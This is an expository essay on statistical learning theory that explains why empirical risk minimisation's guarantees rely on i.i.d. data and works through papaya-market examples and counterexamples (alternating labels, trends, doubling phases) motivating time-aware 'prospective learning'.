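# Empirical risk minimisation when data change over time: how it fails, and time-aware alternatives

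## What empirical risk minimisation guarantees, and what it assumes

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a general method for learning to predict from examples. The learner starts with a set of candidate predictors and picks the one with the lowest average error on the data seen so far. Fitting a line by least squares is ERM, and training a neural network on labelled images is approximately ERM. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the groundwork of the theory in 1971, and Leslie Valiant started a second line of work in 1984 with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The theory's main result is a guarantee that, given enough data, ERM will very probably find a predictor nearly as good as the best one in the set.

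The guarantee holds if past and future data come from a single distribution that never changes, which is rarely true of weather, prices or consumer tastes. Where the argument for the guarantee uses this condition determines what goes wrong when the condition fails, and what a learner might gain by taking time into account.

### Four rules for choosing a papaya

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), the standard textbook, introduces the theory with an example about papayas. A newcomer to a Pacific island wants to predict from a papaya's look and feel whether it will taste good, based only on the papayas eaten so far. If the only feature is whether a papaya is soft or firm, there are four possible rules: only soft papayas are tasty, only firm ones are, all are, or none are. Suppose that 60% of the papayas in the market are soft, and that 80% of the soft ones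 and 30% of the firm ones taste good.

The *loss* is the penalty for one prediction, here 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss on a fresh papaya from the market. "Soft means tasty" is wrong for a fifth of the soft fruit and three tenths of the firm fruit, so its risk is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. Calling everything tasty has a risk of 0.40, calling nothing tasty 0.60, and "firm means tasty" 0.76. The *Bayes risk* is the lowest risk that any predictor could achieve with the same input. It is 0.24 for predictors that know only the softness, because softness doesn't fully determine taste. A predictor achieves the Bayes risk by giving each input its more probable label.

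The newcomer doesn't know the true proportions and so can't compute any of these numbers, but can compute each rule's *empirical risk*, the share of papayas eaten so far on which the rule would have failed. ERM picks the rule with the lowest empirical risk.

The learner has to fix the *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it can choose from, before looking at the data. This set is written G below. Without that restriction, ERM can overfit badly. If colour and softness are measured so finely that no two papayas are quite alike, a rule could store the recorded taste of every papaya in the sample and answer "not tasty" for all others. That rule makes no mistakes on the sample, but in the textbook's version of the example it is wrong about half of all new papayas.

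Restricting the class can also raise the lowest risk a learner can reach. A newcomer who considered only "everything is tasty" and "nothing is tasty" could never get a risk below 0.40, however many papayas they ate. The guarantee compares ERM only with the best predictor in the class, and that predictor's risk may still be far above the Bayes risk.

### Why the winner on the sample is nearly the true winner

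If a rule is chosen before seeing the data, the law of large numbers ensures that its empirical risk converges to its true risk as the sample grows. But ERM chooses a rule after seeing the data. The more rules it can choose from, the more likely it is to pick a poor one that has a low empirical risk by chance. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, explains that ERM therefore needs a uniform law of large numbers, which bounds the gap between empirical and true risk for every rule in the class at the same time.

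Suppose that such a bound holds, so that for every rule in G the two risks differ by at most ε. Let ĝ be the rule that ERM picks and g any other rule in the class. Then

risk(ĝ) ≤ empirical risk(ĝ) + ε ≤ empirical risk(g) + ε ≤ risk(g) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the uniform bound, and the middle one holds because no rule in the class has lower empirical risk than ĝ. Since g could be the best rule in the class, the risk of ERM's choice is within 2ε of the best rule's risk.

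The first half is a question of how much data makes the uniform bound likely. For losses between 0 and 1 and n independent draws from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability that a single rule's average is off by more than ε at 2·exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). With |G| rules in the class, the chance that any of them is off is therefore at most 2|G|·exp(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no more than a chosen failure probability δ and solving for n gives

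n ≥ ln(2|G|/δ) / (2ε²).

For 1,000 predictors, with ε and δ both set to 0.05, the number of samples needed is the logarithm of 40,000, about 10.6, divided by 0.005, which is 2,120. With that many samples, the chance of a misleading average is about one in 20,000 for each predictor, and the chance that at least one of the 1,000 averages is misleading is at most one in 20. So with probability at least 95%, ERM chooses a predictor whose risk is no more than 0.10 above that of the best of the thousand.

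The size of the class has little effect on the number of samples needed, which grows only with the logarithm of that size. Going from a thousand predictors to a million raises the requirement to only 3,501 samples. Accuracy has a larger effect. Halving ε to 0.025 with the original thousand predictors raises the requirement to 8,478.

Most useful classes are infinite, so counting their predictors doesn't help. In yes-or-no classification, the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* replaces the count. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some predictor in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, each predictor in a class might label papayas tasty if their softness is above a certain cut-off. This class can shatter one point but not two, because no cut-off labels the firmer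 papaya tasty and the softer one not tasty. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many cut-offs.

The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to the VC dimension. Sterkenburg gives the standard example of sine curves with a single adjustable frequency, whose VC dimension is infinite. As he presents it, the fundamental theorem of the field is that ERM learns a class from i.i.d. data (drawn independently from one unchanging distribution) if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The sample size needed then grows in proportion to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε², which is the finite-class formula with the VC dimension in place of the logarithm of the class size.

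These guarantees have two limits even when the distribution is fixed. The 95% describes the procedure before any data arrive and, strictly, does not apply to the particular predictor it produces. The bounds also cover the worst case, so they can be far too pessimistic. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a uniform bound may be valid but numerically loose for models flexible enough to fit their training data perfectly, as large neural networks often are. Why such networks predict well even on i.i.d. data is a separate problem, and nothing below depends on solving it.

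### Two uses of one assumption

The guarantee holds for any distribution, so the formula for n does not depend on how papayas are distributed. It requires only that every example be drawn independently from the same distribution. The proof uses this assumption twice, first to show that the empirical averages converge, and then to show that they converge to the risk on future papayas, which come from the same market as past ones.

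When the distribution can drift, these two uses correspond to two separate sources of error. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) keep the data points independent but let each have its own distribution. They bound the gap between a predictor's average loss on the latest r data points and its current risk by the sum of two terms. The *statistical error* is the distance between the observed average and the risk under the mixture of those r past distributions. The *drift error* is the distance between that mixture and the present distribution. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the drift error is zero. Otherwise, using more data still reduces the statistical error, but it means including older data, which can increase the drift error.

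An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows that convergence does not require identical distributions. In the exercise, each input is drawn independently from its own distribution, and one fixed rule in the class G supplies all the labels. The probability that some predictor in G fits the sample perfectly and yet has an error above ε on the average of the past distributions is still at most |G|·exp(−εn). But this bounds the error only on that average, and the learner will have to predict on future data.

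If the market's habits reversed overnight, a newcomer with data on 10,000 earlier papayas would accurately estimate a rule's old risk as 0.24, but its risk this morning would be 0.76. More data from before the reversal would not reduce this gap. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) makes a similar split into learning error and drift error. It describes predicting the next data point as "hopeless without further assumptions", because that point's distribution may be unrelated to any earlier one. Any theory of learning under change therefore has to assume something about how the future is related to the past.

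### Dependence, covariate shift and concept drift

"Not i.i.d." covers several very different situations. In one, data points depend on one another but their distribution stays the same. Suppose several growers take turns supplying the market, one per day, and today's grower is likely to come back tomorrow. Consecutive papayas resemble each other, yet the overall mix of fruit never changes. A process whose statistical behaviour is the same at every starting time is *stationary*. Dependence of this sort mostly slows learning, since the newcomer learns less about the market from a hundred papayas from one grower than from a hundred papayas from a hundred growers.

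*Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) studies a simple case in which each label depends only on the current input and the inputs form a stationary Markov chain, meaning that each input depends on the past only through the one just before it. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for ERM on stationary time series more broadly. The faster dependence fades, the less it weakens the guarantees. Brock and Nagler measure this fading with mixing coefficients, which quantify how far events k steps apart are from being independent. Under their conditions, the main term of the learning error shrinks at the same rate as with independent data, even when dependence fades fairly slowly.

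The dependence between observations does have to fade, though. If a coin flip on the first day decides which of two growers will supply the market for ever, the process is stationary, but the average over both growers can't be learned from a single history. For a newcomer who has lived through one of these histories, the relevant risk is the one for the grower who was chosen, not the average over both.

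The joint distribution of inputs and labels can itself change in two main ways. *Covariate shift* is a change in how often each input occurs, while the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. *Concept drift* is a change in that probability. In the papaya market, covariate shift might mean that soft fruit falls from 60% to 20% of the supply. Concept drift might mean that the relation between softness and taste reverses, so that 20% of soft papayas and 70% of firm ones taste good.

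| Rule | Risk in the original market | After covariate shift | After concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft means tasty | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Firm means tasty | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Everything is tasty | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nothing is tasty | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In this example, covariate shift slightly raises the risk of the best rule but leaves it the best, while concept drift makes it the worst. Covariate shift can still change which rule is best if the class lacks the optimal predictor. For a newcomer restricted to the two rules that ignore softness, the better rule is to call everything tasty before the shift and nothing tasty after it. The optimal label for each input hasn't changed, but every rule in the restricted class gives a suboptimal label to some inputs, so the best rule depends on how often each input occurs.

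Real data can have dependent data points, changing inputs and a changing relation between inputs and outputs all at once, and the changes may or may not follow a pattern.

### The goal restated for data that arrive in time

If every future moment may have its own distribution, a predictor no longer has a single risk, and the goal of learning needs a new definition. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives one, and De Silva's doctoral thesis, *Prospective Learning and Control* (2026), explains it at greater length.

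They treat the data as a *stochastic process*, a random sequence Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, … in which each Zₜ is a pair of an input Xₜ and a label Yₜ. De Silva's earlier work instead used a list of distributions, one for each moment. De Silva explains that this wasn't enough because it leaves out how one data point depends on another, so it can't describe the future *given* what has already happened. In the two-grower market, for example, every day has the same distribution when viewed from before the coin flip, and only the history shows which grower will stay.

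Classical ERM returns one rule from inputs to labels, but the learner now returns a sequence h = (h₁, h₂, h₃, …) with one rule for each moment, or equivalently a single function h(t, x) of the time and the input. If all the rules are identical, h is a *time-agnostic predictor*, which is what ordinary ERM produces. A *time-aware predictor* may give the same input different labels at different times. For example, it can use the rule that soft means tasty in the dry season and the rule that firm means tasty in the wet season.

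To score such a sequence after the data up to time t, average its losses over everything still to come:

ℓ̄ₜ(h) = lim sup, as τ → ∞, of (1/τ) · Σ ℓ(s, hₛ(Xₛ), Yₛ), with s running from t + 1 to t + τ.

Here ℓ is the loss of a single prediction, which lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on time. If the running average converges, the limit superior is its limit. If the average keeps fluctuating, the limit superior is the highest level it keeps returning to, so a predictor can't score well just by having a low average some of the time.

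The score depends on a future that hasn't happened yet. The *prospective risk* is therefore its expected value given the data so far:

Rₜ(h) = E[ ℓ̄ₜ(h) | Z₁, …, Zₜ ].

The *prospective Bayes risk*, R⋆ₜ, is the lowest prospective risk that any sequence of rules can reach if its choice depends only on the data up to time t. The sequence can be chosen with full knowledge of how the process works, but without knowledge of its future outcomes.

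Both quantities depend on the history, which departs from the classical theory. Suppose that in the two-grower market one grower's fruit is easy to judge, with a Bayes risk of 0.10, and the other's is hard, with a Bayes risk of 0.40. As tastings accumulate, the prospective Bayes risk moves towards 0.10 in some histories and 0.40 in others. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* takes the more traditional approach of testing ERM's choice on a fresh draw independent of the sample, but acknowledges that out-of-sample measures conditional on the data have a more attractive interpretation for time series. For i.i.d. data the difference disappears, since the prospective Bayes risk equals the ordinary Bayes risk at every t, and De Silva recovers the classical theory as a special case.

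An average loss over an infinite future does not depend on any finite stretch of it. A predictor that is wrong for the next million steps and right ever after has a long-run loss of zero, though it would be of little use to anyone relying on it during those steps. De Silva and colleagues also define a discounted version, (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(s−t−1) · ℓ(hₛ(Xₛ), Yₛ), summed over all s after t, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. It gives the near future more weight, and they introduce it for processes in which the present does not help predict the distant future.

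A learner is *strong* for a family of processes if its prospective risk Rₜ(h) eventually gets arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk R⋆ₜ. That is, for every margin ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, there is a time after which Rₜ(h) − R⋆ₜ is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever process in the family produced the data. A learner is *weak* if there is some fixed ε > 0 such that, for every δ, it eventually beats a chance-level predictor by more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if guessing has a risk of 0.50 and the Bayes risk is 0.10, a learner whose risk levels off at 0.30 is weak but not strong.

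In classical binary classification, weak and strong learnability are equivalent, meaning that if some learner can beat chance on every distribution, another can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. This equivalence already fails when the theory restricts which distributions may occur. De Silva and colleagues leave open when, if ever, it holds for stochastic processes. On some of these processes, ordinary ERM is not even a weak learner.

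## Counterexamples in which the guarantee fails

Suppose that the pattern in the papaya market reversed every night instead of once. "Soft means tasty" would then have a risk of 0.24 on odd days and 0.76 on even days, and all four rules would have an average risk of 0.50. Even after eating papayas for decades, a newcomer who compared the rules by their average risk would have no reason to prefer one over another. Someone who kept track of the days could switch rules every morning and be wrong only 24% of the time.

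In 2023, De Silva and colleagues used an alternating sequence like this one to motivate the conjecture that sequences of distributions fall into three classes: those that a classical learner can learn, those that only a learner that models the change can learn, and those that no learner can learn. If the second class exists, learning for a changing future is, in their words, "more difficult in kind" than classical learning. They had no proof at the time, and no measure of complexity for deciding which class a given sequence belongs to.

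The following year, De Silva and colleagues proved that ERM over fixed rules can fail. They showed in Proposition 1 that time-agnostic ERM is not even a weak learner on some stochastic processes, and that on others it is a weak learner but not a strong one. The proof consists of two examples small enough to work by hand.

### Labels that flip at every step

In the first example, the input x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is 0 or 1. At odd steps, label 1 has probability θ when x = 1 and 1 − θ when x = −1. At even steps, these two probabilities swap. All draws are independent. The noise level θ lies between 0 and 1/2. When θ = 0, the input and the parity of the step determine the label.

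Take any fixed rule g and any input, and suppose that g answers 1 there. If label 1 has probability p at odd steps, it has probability 1 − p at even steps. The rule therefore errs with probability 1 − p at odd steps and p at even steps, and these sum to 1. The sum is the same if g answers 0. Averaging over inputs gives

R₁(g) + R₂(g) = 1,

where R₁ and R₂ are the risks at odd and even steps. Half of all steps are odd, so by the law of large numbers the long-run loss of every fixed rule is (R₁ + R₂)/2 = 1/2. A coin toss does equally well, so ERM is not a weak learner here. The argument places no limit on the number or complexity of the rules, and a large neural network that sees only x would also have a long-run loss of 1/2.

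With θ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps of data, all four possible rules have empirical risks close to 0.5. ERM still returns whichever rule happens to have the lowest, typically about 0.495.

A rule that distinguishes odd steps from even ones can predict the more likely label at every step. Its risk is θ, or min(θ, 1 − θ) if θ may exceed 1/2. The published proof gives the prospective Bayes risk as zero, which is correct only if there is no noise. The conclusion still holds after this error is corrected, because the risk is below 1/2 unless the labels are fair coin tosses.

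ERM can also fail when the labels flip less often than every step. In a 2023 simulation by De Silva and colleagues, two tasks alternated every 500 steps. In task A, one class of points clustered around (1, 1) and the other around (−1, −1), with unit variance in each direction. Task B swapped the two labels. *Follow-the-leader*, which reruns ERM on all past data at every step, learned task A but failed completely on task B. They suspected that the model's weights were biased towards A. The order of the tasks supports this, because A came first and so has always had at least as many steps as B, which means the past data never favour B's rule. The best rule for A errs on 8% of A's points and 92% of B's, which again averages 1/2.

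### Labels that flip at one input in three

The second example of Proposition 1 is less extreme than a complete reversal of every label, because the label probabilities change at only one input. The input is −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3. Label 1 always has probability θ at input −1 and 1 − θ at input 1. At input 0, it has probability θ at odd steps and 1 − θ at even steps.

The best fixed rule answers 0 at −1 and 1 at 1, and errs with probability θ at each. At the middle input it is wrong half the time on average, whatever it answers. Its long-run loss is therefore

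(θ + θ + 1/2)/3 = 1/6 + 2θ/3.

A time-aware rule can achieve an error rate of θ at all three inputs. Without noise, its error rate is 0, compared with 0.167 for empirical risk minimisation. With θ = 0.1, the rates are 0.10 and 0.233. In general, the gap is (1 − 2θ)/6, which is positive for every θ below 1/2.

The published proof gives a lower bound of 1/3, but the noiseless calculation gives 1/6. The proof adds the risks at odd and even steps, but the time average is half that sum. In the thesis, De Silva halves the sum in the first example but keeps 1/3 in the second. The proposition still holds with 1/6, which is above the Bayes risk of zero.

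ERM finds the best fixed rule once it has enough examples. Without noise, it needs only one example at −1 and one at 1. The chance that t draws miss a particular input is (2/3)ᵗ, so the chance of missing either is at most 2·(2/3)ᵗ, or about 0.0006 after 20 steps. The proof gives 2·3⁻ᵗ, which is too small, but both expressions go to zero. With noise, ERM needs more examples to identify the more likely label at each of the two inputs, but it eventually does so by the law of large numbers. ERM therefore beats the chance level of 0.50 by a fixed margin but never approaches the Bayes risk, so it is a weak learner but not a strong one.

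A second simulation from 2023 has the same structure with continuous inputs. Task A is as before, but task B has one class around (1, −1) and the other around (−1, 1). A rule that uses only the sign of the first coordinate errs on 16% of points in either task, and no fixed rule has a lower average error. The best rule for each task alone errs on 8%. In the simulation, follow-the-leader settled on a fixed rule whose error was reasonably low on both tasks, though higher than that of the best rule for each.

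### Distributions that shift back and forth

In both examples from the proposition, the inputs keep the same distribution and only the labels change. De Silva and colleagues also work out a case in which the input distribution changes. The label is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean of −μ for one class and μ for the other. At every other step, both means move to the right by Δ.

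With μ = σ = 1 and Δ = 2, the classes have means −1 and 1 at unshifted steps, and the best cut-off between them is 0. At shifted steps the means are 1 and 3, and the best cut-off is 2. The more likely label for an input between 0 and 2 therefore alternates from one step to the next.

The best compromise is a cut-off at 1. At unshifted steps this misclassifies half of the upper class, whose mean lies exactly on the cut-off, and 2.3% of the lower class. At shifted steps the two classes exchange these error rates. The average is 0.26, against a Bayes risk of 0.16 for a rule that moves its cut-off with the data. In general, a cut-off midway between the two best ones has a risk of

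½·[Φ(Δ/2σ − μ/σ) + Φ(−Δ/2σ − μ/σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The Bayes risk is Φ(−μ/σ). The two agree at Δ = 0, and with μ = σ = 1 a shift of Δ = 1 raises the fixed rule's risk only to 0.19. So the cost of ignoring time can be small, and it grows with the size of the change.

### A steady trend

The examples so far keep returning to the same two distributions, but under a trend the distribution never returns to an earlier one. Suppose the outcome at step t is Y = 0.01t, with no input and no noise, and the learner predicts it with one constant under squared loss. ERM gives the average of the past outcomes. After 1,000 steps this is 5.005, while the next outcome is 10.01.

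The average squared error on the training data is 8.33, and the squared error on the next outcome is 25.05. Both errors grow with the square of the sample size, and the error on the next outcome stays at about three times the training error. After 10,000 steps, the fitted constant is about 50 and the next outcome is about 100.

This example uses squared loss, which has no upper limit, so it lies outside a theory that assumes losses between 0 and 1. Any constant prediction has an infinite long-run average loss. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) describes a classification problem with a trend and a bounded loss. The inputs fall into two clusters, each 10 to 11 units from a centre that moves slightly at every step. An input's label depends on which side of the centre it lies on.

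Suppose that the centre moves by 0.01 per step and reaches 10 after 1,000 steps. Until then, the upper cluster stays above 10 and the lower one never rises above 0, so any cut-off between 0 and 10 has zero training error. If the learner picks 5, the lower cluster reaches the cut-off at step 1,500 and has passed it entirely by step 1,600. From then on, the rule assigns every input to the upper class and is wrong half the time, so its long-run loss is 1/2. In simulations of this process, Bai and colleagues found that follow-the-leader did worse than a network that received powers of t as extra inputs.

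### Phases that double in length

ERM can also do worse than chance. In the first example without noise, let A be the labelling at odd steps and B the reversed one. Now suppose that A and B alternate in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps instead of at every step.

The 512-step phase ends at step 1,023. If it was an A phase, A has held for 512 + 128 + 32 + 8 + 2 = 682 steps and B for 341. The rule that fits A then has a training error of 341/1,023 = 1/3, and ERM chooses it. A rule that always answers 1 is wrong about half the time in either phase, so its training error is about 1/2.

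The next 1,024 steps are a B phase, and the rule ERM chose gets all of them wrong. Counting from step 1,024, its average loss is 1 at the end of that phase. It falls to 1/3 at the end of the following A phase, rises to 0.71 after the next B phase, falls to 1/3 again, and rises to 0.68. The peaks approach 2/3, so the prospective loss is 2/3. The rule that always answers 1 is in the same class and has a long-run loss of 1/2, but ERM did not select it because it had a higher loss on the past data.

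More data does not help. About a third of the way into the next phase, B overtakes A in the total count and ERM switches to the rule that fits B. That rule also has a long-run loss of 2/3, because later A phases will keep dominating the running average. ERM's training error moves between 1/3 and 1/2.

The gap between ERM's training error and its long-run loss widens when phases grow faster. If each phase is r times as long as the one before, the training error at the end of a phase is close to 1/(r + 1) and the long-run loss is r/(r + 1). When phases triple in length, these are 1/4 and 3/4. Steve Hanneke's *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) uses tripling phases to construct a process in which the fraction of time spent on each of two inputs never converges.

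*One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) gives a more extreme construction. Phase k lasts 2^(k²) steps, and a fair coin toss decides whether every outcome in it is 0 or 1. By the end of the fourth phase, all earlier phases together make up less than 1% of the data. The past average at the end of a phase is therefore close to that phase's outcome, and the training error of the best constant approaches zero at the ends of successive phases. Its long-run loss is 1, because infinitely many later phases will have the other outcome, each long enough to outweigh everything before it. Even a learner that knew how this process works could not get below 1/2, since it can't predict the coin tosses. With the doubling phases, by contrast, a learner that knew the schedule would make no errors.

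### Two different failures

The table compares the five main examples. The first two rows use θ = 0.1, and the trend row covers only the 1,000 steps after training because the long-run average is infinite.

| Example | Training error of ERM's choice | Its later loss | Best fixed rule | Best time-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip at every step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Flip at one input in three | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
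| Shifting distributions | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Trend, squared loss | 8.33 | 108.33 | 8.33 | 0 |
| Doubling phases, no noise | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the past and the future contain odd and even steps in the same proportion, so a rule's average loss on past data converges to its long-run loss in the future. The classical argument still holds with long-run loss in place of risk, and ERM ends up within 2ε of the best fixed rule, but that rule is poor. De Silva calls these "failures of representation" because the learner has to answer with a single rule and no single rule is good enough.

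In these cases, the training error is a reliable estimate of later loss, but it does not identify the cause. In the three-input example, a learner that ignores time has a training error of 0.23. More than half of this error comes from using the same answer at odd and even steps, but all of it could easily be mistaken for noise.

When each phase lasts twice as long as the one before, the past average itself is a poor guide to the future. The sample loss and true loss of ERM's choice differ by 1/3 after 1,023 steps, and still do after about a million. The uniform bound therefore fails for every ε below 1/3, and the hypothesis that is best on the sample is not close to the true best.

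The trend combines both failures. Over steps 1,001 to 2,000, even the best constant, 15.005, has an average squared error of 8.33, because no constant can follow a trend. ERM's constant is 10 units lower, which adds 10² = 100 to that error. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from fitting the constant to data from the wrong period.

*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* gives an example in which nearest neighbour fails to extrapolate even though a fixed rule labels every input correctly. Nearest neighbour gives each new input the label of the closest past input. Like ERM over all possible rules, it makes no training errors. The inputs lie between 0 and 1. In each phase, random points fill one half of the interval, while a smaller number of evenly spaced points, fixed in advance, fall in the other half. The halves then swap roles for the next phase. The evenly spaced points always have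 one label and the random points the other, so the relation between input and label never changes.

After 3,630 steps, the upper half contains 900 evenly spaced points from the latest phase and at most 30 random ones from earlier phases. The next phase scatters millions of random points over that half. On average, nearest neighbour gives at least 29 in 30 of them the wrong label, that of the evenly spaced points. Its long-run loss approaches 1 as the phases continue. Hanneke notes that most common learning methods, including support vector machines with radial kernels, also fail on similar constructions. The learner fails even though a good fixed rule exists, because the 900 recent points are unrepresentative of those that follow.

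### Is the hypothesis class to blame?

A sceptic could reply that the first three examples show nothing wrong with ERM, because it is guaranteed only to come close to the best predictor in the class, and it does. The fault would lie with whoever chose a class with no good predictor, like the newcomer who considered only "everything is tasty" and "nothing is tasty".

This is a correct reading of Proposition 1. The proposition restricts ERM to fixed rules and compares it with a benchmark that may use any sequence of rules, so the proof takes only a few lines. De Silva agrees about where the fault lies, writing that no amount of data and no choice of optimisation method or regularisation can close the gap.

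A richer class usually fixes the problems of a poor one, but here it may not help. The shifting distributions show when it does. If μ and σ stay at 1 but the shift increases from 2 to 10, the class means are −1 and 1 at unshifted steps and 9 and 11 at shifted ones. The best single cut-off then has a risk of 0.33. A rule with three cut-offs, at 0, 5 and 10, can treat the two pairs of classes separately and has a risk of 0.16, the same as a time-aware rule. In this case the sceptic's diagnosis fully explains the failure, because the input shows whether a step is shifted and a more flexible fixed rule can use that information. With a shift of 2, the distributions overlap too much for this to work, and the single cut-off at 1, with a risk of 0.26, is already the best of all fixed rules, simple or complex.

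A short calculation gives the general condition for two alternating distributions in which the inputs occur equally often. At some input, let label 1 have probability p₁ at odd steps and p₂ at even steps. A time-aware rule can reach an average error of

½·[min(p₁, 1 − p₁) + min(p₂, 1 − p₂)]

there, and a fixed rule can reach

½·min(p₁ + p₂, 2 − p₁ − p₂).

The two are equal if p₁ and p₂ lie on the same side of 1/2, and otherwise the fixed rule does worse. For example, the fixed rule does equally well when the probability changes from 0.6 to 0.9, but slightly worse when it changes from 0.45 to 0.55. De Silva and colleagues noted in 2023 that label probabilities can change dramatically without harm as long as the boundary between the classes stays in place. When the more likely label changes, a richer class of rules helps only if the input contains information about the time.

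Including time in the input gives ordinary ERM good predictors to choose from, because rules can then depend on both t and x. Prospective ERM is built on this idea. But the classical guarantee doesn't carry over automatically, because a learner trained on steps 1 to 1,000 will never see any of those times again. The set of all functions of t and x includes rules that fit every past label and give arbitrary answers from step 1,001 onwards. Unless the class also limits how rules may vary with time, ERM may therefore choose a rule that fits the past but predicts the future badly.

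In the first example, ERM can approach the Bayes risk if it chooses among rules that repeat every two steps. There are 16 such rules, because any of four rules for odd steps can be paired with any of four for even steps. Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent draws even if their distributions differ, so the finite-class formula still works when the data contain equally many odd and even steps. About 1,300 steps are then enough for ERM to come within 0.10 of the Bayes risk with 95% probability, whereas no number of steps is enough if ERM chooses among fixed rules.

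## Where time-agnostic learning still works, and how far retraining on recent data goes

A fixed rule fails on the alternating labels because the best answer to the same input keeps changing. In much other data that violate the i.i.d. assumption, a single rule stays best throughout, even though the points may depend on one another or the mix of inputs may shift. Ordinary ERM then needs more data but not a different kind of predictor. When the best rule does change, the usual remedy is to retrain on recent data. How well this works depends on how fast the rule changes compared with how fast the learner can learn it.

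### What dependence costs

Suppose that two growers supply the papaya market, and that each day's grower returns the next day with probability 0.9. A newcomer wants to estimate the share of days that belong to the first grower. Two days that are k apart have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ, because 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Over a long record, these correlations multiply the variance of the observed share by

1 + 2·(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 1 + 2·4 = 9.

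A standard error of 0.01 would take 2,500 independent days, but in this market it takes 22,500, so n days have an *effective sample size* of about n/9. If growers return with probability 0.99, the divisor rises from 9 to 99. If they always return, no amount of data is enough, as in the earlier case where a single coin flip decides the grower for ever.

The factor also depends on what the newcomer is averaging. Suppose the newcomer tastes one papaya a day and averages the losses of a rule that errs on 10% of one grower's fruit and 40% of the other's. Most of the variation in these losses comes from differences between individual papayas rather than between growers, so the factor falls from 9 to 1.96. The newcomer therefore needs only about twice as much data to estimate this rule's risk.

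Proofs that cover a whole hypothesis class typically split the sequence into blocks and use only blocks separated by gaps. If the process is *mixing*, meaning that dependence fades with distance in time, these blocks behave almost like independent draws, and the classical argument works with blocks in place of points. In the market above, knowing today's grower changes the probabilities 20 days ahead by only 0.6 percentage points. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) notes that mixing holds for some Markov processes and for some hidden Markov processes, in which an unobserved state drives the data.

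For some learners, dependence between observations barely affects how fast the error falls as data accumulate, provided the dependence fades exponentially over time. *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes* (2016) gives learning rates for support vector machines with squared loss on several kinds of mixing process. The rates essentially match the best possible ones with Gaussian kernels and come close with generic kernels.

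### Inputs that change while the rule stays fixed

Covariate shift does no lasting harm to ERM if the past data cover the inputs that will matter later and, as in the papaya market, the class contains a rule that is optimal at every input.

If the class contains no such rule, the learner can still correct for the shift by weighting. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) treats the case in which both input distributions are known. The learner multiplies each past loss by the ratio of the input's future frequency to its past frequency. When soft fruit falls from 60% to 20% of the supply, soft papayas get a weight of 1/3 and firm ones a weight of 2. The weighted error of "everything is tasty" is then 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.60, which is its true risk after the shift. Unequal weights reduce precision, so 1,000 weighted tastings here give about as precise an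 estimate as 600 ordinary ones. Weighting also requires the future mix, which is often unknown.

A shift in the labels can do more harm. Lemberger and Panico use *prior shift* for a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. In the original market, 60% of papayas are tasty, and 80% of the tasty ones and 30% of the others are soft. If a bad season cuts the tasty share to 20%, a soft papaya is tasty with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24) = 0.40, so the best prediction for soft fruit changes from tasty to not tasty. Prior shift is thus a form of concept drift, but it is unusually easy to correct. Lemberger and Panico describe a method that needs only new, unlabelled inputs. It starts with a guess at the new label shares, uses them to adjust the old model's probabilities, averages the adjusted probabilities over the new inputs to get a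 better estimate, and repeats.

*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* gives a condition on the input process that determines whether a learner can handle every fixed, noise-free rule. For every way of dividing the set of possible inputs into countably many pieces, the long-run share of points that land in pieces missed by the first n points must tend to zero as n grows. If the condition holds, some learner can train on n labelled examples, freeze its predictor, and reach a long-run loss that tends to zero as n grows, whatever the rule is. If the condition fails, no learner can achieve this for every rule, whether it freezes its predictor or keeps adjusting to new inputs without seeing their labels.

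All stationary processes satisfy the condition, and so do many whose input frequencies never converge. For example, a process that switches between two inputs in phases of tripling length satisfies it, because the learner soon sees both inputs. If the time is part of the input, the condition fails, because each moment can be a separate piece that never recurs. No time-aware learner can therefore learn every possible pattern of change.

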